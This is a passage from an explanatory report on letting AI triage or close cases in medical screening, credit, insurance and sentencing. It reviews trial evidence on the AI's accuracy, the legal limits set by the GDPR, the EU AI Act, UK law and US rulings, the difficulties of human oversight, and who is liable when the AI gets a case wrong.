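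A breast-screening programme would never accept that error rate, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so the alternative to the software is often no examination at all. The disease also usually progresses slowly, and a patient whose disease the software misses should get another chance to have it detected a year later. Scotland's national eye-screening programme has used a similar approach since the early 2010s, with an older program that clears photographs in which it finds no disease and sends the rest to human graders.

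The second example is ChestLink, a chest X-ray system for which the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022. It writes the final report on X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves all others to radiologists. This is the simplest form of routing, in which the AI can only report that an X-ray is normal.

The Danish study described at the start tested ChestLink. The study's figures imply that ChestLink cleared about 130 films, of which about 10 were abnormal, though only one had a critical finding. So about one in 13 clearances was wrong, despite a sensitivity of 99.1%, because nearly three-quarters of the patients had an abnormal film. In the silent trial in the British health service, which had a different mix of patients and a stricter definition of a miss, the figure was one in 400.

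Clearing films is much safer when the disease is rare. In PRAIM, across both groups of women, radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 of the films the AI had tagged as normal. These 45 cancers were 1.6% of all the cancers they found.

### From one reader to none

The MASAI trial strongly supports using AI to decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. The trial was large and randomised, it measured missed cancers directly, and AI routing cut human readings by almost half.

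It offers much less support for removing the first radiologist, because a threshold that is safe for dropping the second reader can be far too high for dropping both. If no radiologist had read the films scored 1 to 9, the programme would have missed every cancer among them. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, indicates how many that might be. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9%, about one in eight, would have had no reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which would still leave about one in 15 unread.

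Full routing in breast screening would need a lower threshold, as in the German scenario, where the AI would close 57% of cases instead of more than 90%. That scenario is the best available argument for full routing. Missing 20 of 1,679 cancers might be a reasonable exchange for sparing 1,905 women a recall, especially if radiologists used the saved time to find more cancers in the remaining films. But a trial would have to leave the closed cases unread and count the interval cancers.

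In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI closed no cases. Two radiologists read every film without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the film went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had picked it out. The researchers could then work out which cancers the conference would have seen if only the AI, or the AI and one radiologist, had chosen the films. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports the study's finding that AI alone was on a par with two radiologists. This is good evidence on accuracy, and better than a test on stored data, because doctors followed up women whom only the AI had flagged.

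A live system also has to keep its thresholds set correctly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI in England's health service. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the AI caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect care. They had to reset the threshold because the new mammograms differed too much from the stored ones.

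If the threshold drifts too high in a system like MASAI's, one person instead of two will read some scans with cancer. Under full routing, no one would read those scans, and the programme might not find out until women developed symptoms.

The stored data therefore gave a fair indication of whether AI could help, but a poor one of how screening programmes would use it. In both simulations, the AI cleared some films and marked others as suspicious on its own. In live breast screening, programmes used the AI's score as a tag, an alert or a reason to add a second reader.

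### What programmes had adopted by late 2026

Breast-screening programmes have begun using AI, mostly to cope with a shortage of radiologists. Vara says that 40% of Germany's screening centres use its software on more than 80,000 mammograms a month. Germany's binding national guideline calls for two radiologists to read each mammogram. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark also use AI, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and Britain.

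Expert opinion has moved in the same direction. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the final MASAI results as confirmation that AI-supported reading has a future in mammography. It endorses using AI to support readers, which is a smaller step than letting AI clear films.

Other countries are still collecting evidence. In October 2026, Ireland's health service was only "exploring" the technology, The Irish Times reported in *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening*. England launched a trial called EDITH on 23 November 2026. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, says it will test at 30 sites whether software can replace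 the second reader; the first reader would stay. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

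## Responsibility, law and the limits on automated decisions

In live breast screening, a radiologist still reads every mammogram, partly because nobody has yet run a trial of full routing. Even if trials went well, a hospital, bank or court could accept that a router makes fewer errors and still reject it, because institutions have duties to each person as well as a duty to reduce errors on average.

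### What a good average leaves out

Suppose a benefits agency refuses a disabled man's claim because an old record wrongly shows that he has a job. He needs to learn the reason, point out the mistake and reach someone with the power to change the decision. If the refusal has made him lose his home, he also deserves to have someone take responsibility for it. Telling him that the agency now decides 95% of claims correctly, up from 90% last year, doesn't meet any of these needs.

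In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know how an institution reaches its decisions so that they can look after their own interests within it. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson go further in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that a person who judges others should be someone who could be judged in turn, and that no AI meets this condition, however accurate it is.

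The argument is strongest where people cannot choose another provider, as with courts and benefits agencies. But a patient with a chest X-ray mostly wants the right diagnosis, so she might well prefer a router like the one in the earlier example, which got 51 more films in 1,000 right than radiologists alone.

Decisions that nobody answers for can go badly wrong, as they did at Michigan's unemployment agency. Between 2013 and 2015, its software, MiDAS, decided without any human review that thousands of claimants had committed fraud. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of these decisions and found 93% of them wrong. Many claimants found out late because the notices went to online accounts they had stopped using. Human involvement was not much of a safeguard, since 44% of the fraud findings were wrong in another 31,206 cases where staff had played some part. MiDAS was so inaccurate that no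 sensible routing system would have left these cases to it, so the scandal is weak evidence of what people are owed when a good system makes the decision.

One objection to the argument is that human explanations can be unreliable. A loan officer may say he rejected an applicant because her income was too low when he was really put off by her accent. With a model, the bank can at least change one fact, rerun it and see whether the answer changes.

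Another objection is that a person can explain and reconsider a decision without having made it. On this view, people are owed access to a human reviewer, and a router can provide that through appeals. Appeals do much less good if few people use them. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials. These denials were probably less justified than average, but many people who never appealed would presumably have won too.

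Appeals are even less useful to a patient whose cancer was missed. The hospital has told her that her film is normal, so she has no reason to ask for a second look.

### May a router close cases alone?

The answer depends on the place and the kind of decision.

| Rule | May the AI decide some cases alone? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | If the effect on the person is significant, only with a contract that requires it, a law that authorises it or explicit consent |
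| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if people can monitor, override and stop the system |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Yes, with safeguards, but health and other sensitive data face tighter limits |
| California, Arizona and Texas, health insurance | It may approve treatment but not refuse it as medically unnecessary |
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin sentencing | No |

### Article 22 and the credit score

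The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are both based "solely on automated processing" of personal data and have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her her score but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

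The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, OQ, the loan applicant, would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA, which produced it, would not have had to. The CJEU also held that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody complains.

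A bank whose router lets the AI refuse loans therefore needs one of the three exceptions. Explicit consent works only if customers have a real choice. The contract exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary", which is hard to show when the bank employs people who could make the same decision. Europe's data-protection authorities accept in their guidance that volume can make automation necessary, for example when a firm must shortlist candidates from tens of thousands of job applications. The third exception applies when a law authorises the decision, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a suitable purpose.

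Because health data belong to a special category, even with an exception a hospital would also need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. This applies only if clearing a film affects the patient significantly, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that it doesn't, since a wrong all-clear can delay cancer treatment.

The preamble treats accuracy as a safeguard, calling for sound statistical methods and measures to keep the risk of error low, but better accuracy is not one of the exceptions in Article 22. A bank could therefore break the law even if it proved that its router makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Uber was fined €825 million over Article 22 decisions, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

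The ruling also matters when a human is in the loop, because a lender gains nothing legally from having an employee who refuses everyone with a low score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how closely banks followed the score. The court set no percentage for this. A high rate of agreement need not mean that the AI made the decision. The radiologists in the lung-clot study rarely disagreed with the AI, but they had also read the scans themselves.

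In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. This would remove the main obstacle for a bank's router. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had yet to agree its own. The existing text applies until they finish.

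### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include those for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, but not those for detecting financial fraud. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

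A router could meet these requirements without a person looking at every case, if trained staff monitored its results and had the power to reopen cases or switch it off. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A system that complies with Article 14 still has to comply with the GDPR, so a bank may need to satisfy both.

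Article 14 does not yet apply. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which included medical devices when the Act passed.

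### Britain allows it with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, an organisation may automate most decisions with significant effects if it tells people about the decision, lets them make their case, gives them access to a person who can intervene, and lets them contest the result. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

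A British bank could therefore let a router make the final decision on loan applications. It would need the safeguards for approvals as well as refusals, because the general rule covers any legal effect. The parallel rule for the police covers only adverse legal effects. A British hospital is in a position closer to that of an EU hospital, because decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or law.

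The Act counts a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, says that the person involved must review the case before the decision takes effect and must have the training and authority to change it. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases remain automated. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, so a hospital could not argue that its radiologists, by choosing the router's threshold, are involved in every case.

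The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green, the closest example to a router in the regulator's work. The manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as automated, although a person clicked the button. Most of the employers it spoke to believed they were using AI only for advice. They now have to review every candidate properly or apply the safeguards for automated decisions, and openly declaring that they use a router may be the more honest choice.

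The regulator, which became the Information Commission in September 2026, had not finalised its guidance by mid-November. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a company that designs a router to follow the draft guidance may have to change the router.

### American insurers and a Wisconsin sentence

Several American states have passed narrower rules for health insurers, which decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. California's law, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI but allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial personally. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", which could restrict even the advice these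 systems give doctors.

These laws allow a one-sided router, in which the AI approves requests that clearly qualify and a doctor decides the rest. Wrong approvals cost the insurer money but do not deprive a patient of treatment. The arrangement gives up some accuracy because the AI is not allowed to make a refusal final, even if it is better than doctors at spotting unnecessary treatment.

Requiring a person to sign off on a decision does not guarantee that they review it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the software only sped up payment for routine procedures.

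Criminal courts have set different limits on automated decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that scored him as likely to reoffend. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that he had a right to an individual sentence rather than one based on people like him.

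Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether that person can safely stay in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and reports that include a score must carry written warnings about its limits.

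A router that decided some sentences without a judge would plainly fail this test. But nobody can check whether a judge has passed it, because a judge who has seen a "high risk" score can nearly always find other reasons for a long sentence, and may not know how much the score influenced him.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which people do poorly. The policies may also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm and blame front-line staff for the results.

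Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls the person who takes this blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the automation.

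A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her description. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Routing keeps staff from being blamed for the cases that the AI closes, since no member of staff handles them. It could expose staff to more blame on the referred cases, because radiologists who read mostly difficult films would have more errors to answer for.

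Green's critique is a strong argument against untested oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, probably because they could see the underlying records. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works and win public approval before it adopts an algorithm.

Such a test is practical. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the overseer's task as signal detection, counting both the errors she catches and her false alarms. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

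In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. In a test with planted errors, staff override 40% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. At those rates, they would correct 20 of the AI's decisions and reverse 19 that were right, so 1,000 reviews would produce one extra correct decision. An agency with that result could not justify the reviews on accuracy. It might still keep them so that someone can explain each decision, but staff who approve 60% of the errors are unlikely to explain decisions well.

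### Who is liable

When the AI closes a case alone, responsibility falls mainly on the organisation that uses it. After Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

The software's maker may also be liable. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will normally have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The directive does not help someone whose only harm is being refused a loan. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous medical devices should accept liability for errors and insure against them.

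A doctor's legal liability when using AI depends partly on whether the treatment is standard care. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) consider eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right and whether the doctor follows it. They expect liability in only two, when the doctor rejects a correct recommendation of standard care or follows an incorrect recommendation to depart from it. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of AI's possible benefit.

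Two experiments with members of the public suggest that jurors would also consider the AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They were not similarly lenient when the doctor rejected advice to give non-standard care.

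In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had overlooked a problem on a scan. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| Missed finding | AI missed it too | AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. Participants read short descriptions alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, and most real claims settle before trial. But the results suggest that a doctor whose job is to overrule the AI has a personal reason not to. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses the AI's flag risks a lawsuit, while one who accepts a false flag has only sent a patient for an unnecessary test.

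Routing avoids this conflict on the films that no radiologist sees, but it moves the risk to the hospital. Courts judge medical care largely by what is customary, and it is customary for a radiologist to read every film. A patient whose cancer the AI missed can ask why no radiologist read hers. Patients whom the router saved from human errors don't know it, so they will not testify for the hospital. A hospital's lawyers may therefore advise against a router even if it would reduce missed cancers overall.

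### What a better AI would change

Greater accuracy would weaken some of these reasons. If an AI made very few errors, human reviewers would have less to catch, and fewer patients would be injured and sue. Custom may change too. Once most hospitals let AI clear normal films, a hospital that insisted on slower and less accurate human reading might have to defend itself.

Value judgements would remain. An AI may correctly put a patient's chance of disease at 20%, but whether she should have more tests still depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a false alarm, and a better estimate of her risk cannot settle that.

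This is a good reason for people to choose the ratio, but it doesn't mean a person must decide every case. A hospital can set the ratio once, in public if necessary, and the router can apply it to every film. Sentencing is different because a judge has to weigh remorse, hardship and mercy as they arise, and no one has agreed in advance how much each should count.

Rights of appeal would also remain, since part of their purpose is to give people a hearing. Appeals need not create much work. If an AI closes 850 of 1,000 cases and 2% of the people affected ask for a review, staff have 17 cases to reconsider instead of 850. The reviewers should first judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, because otherwise they may repeat it.
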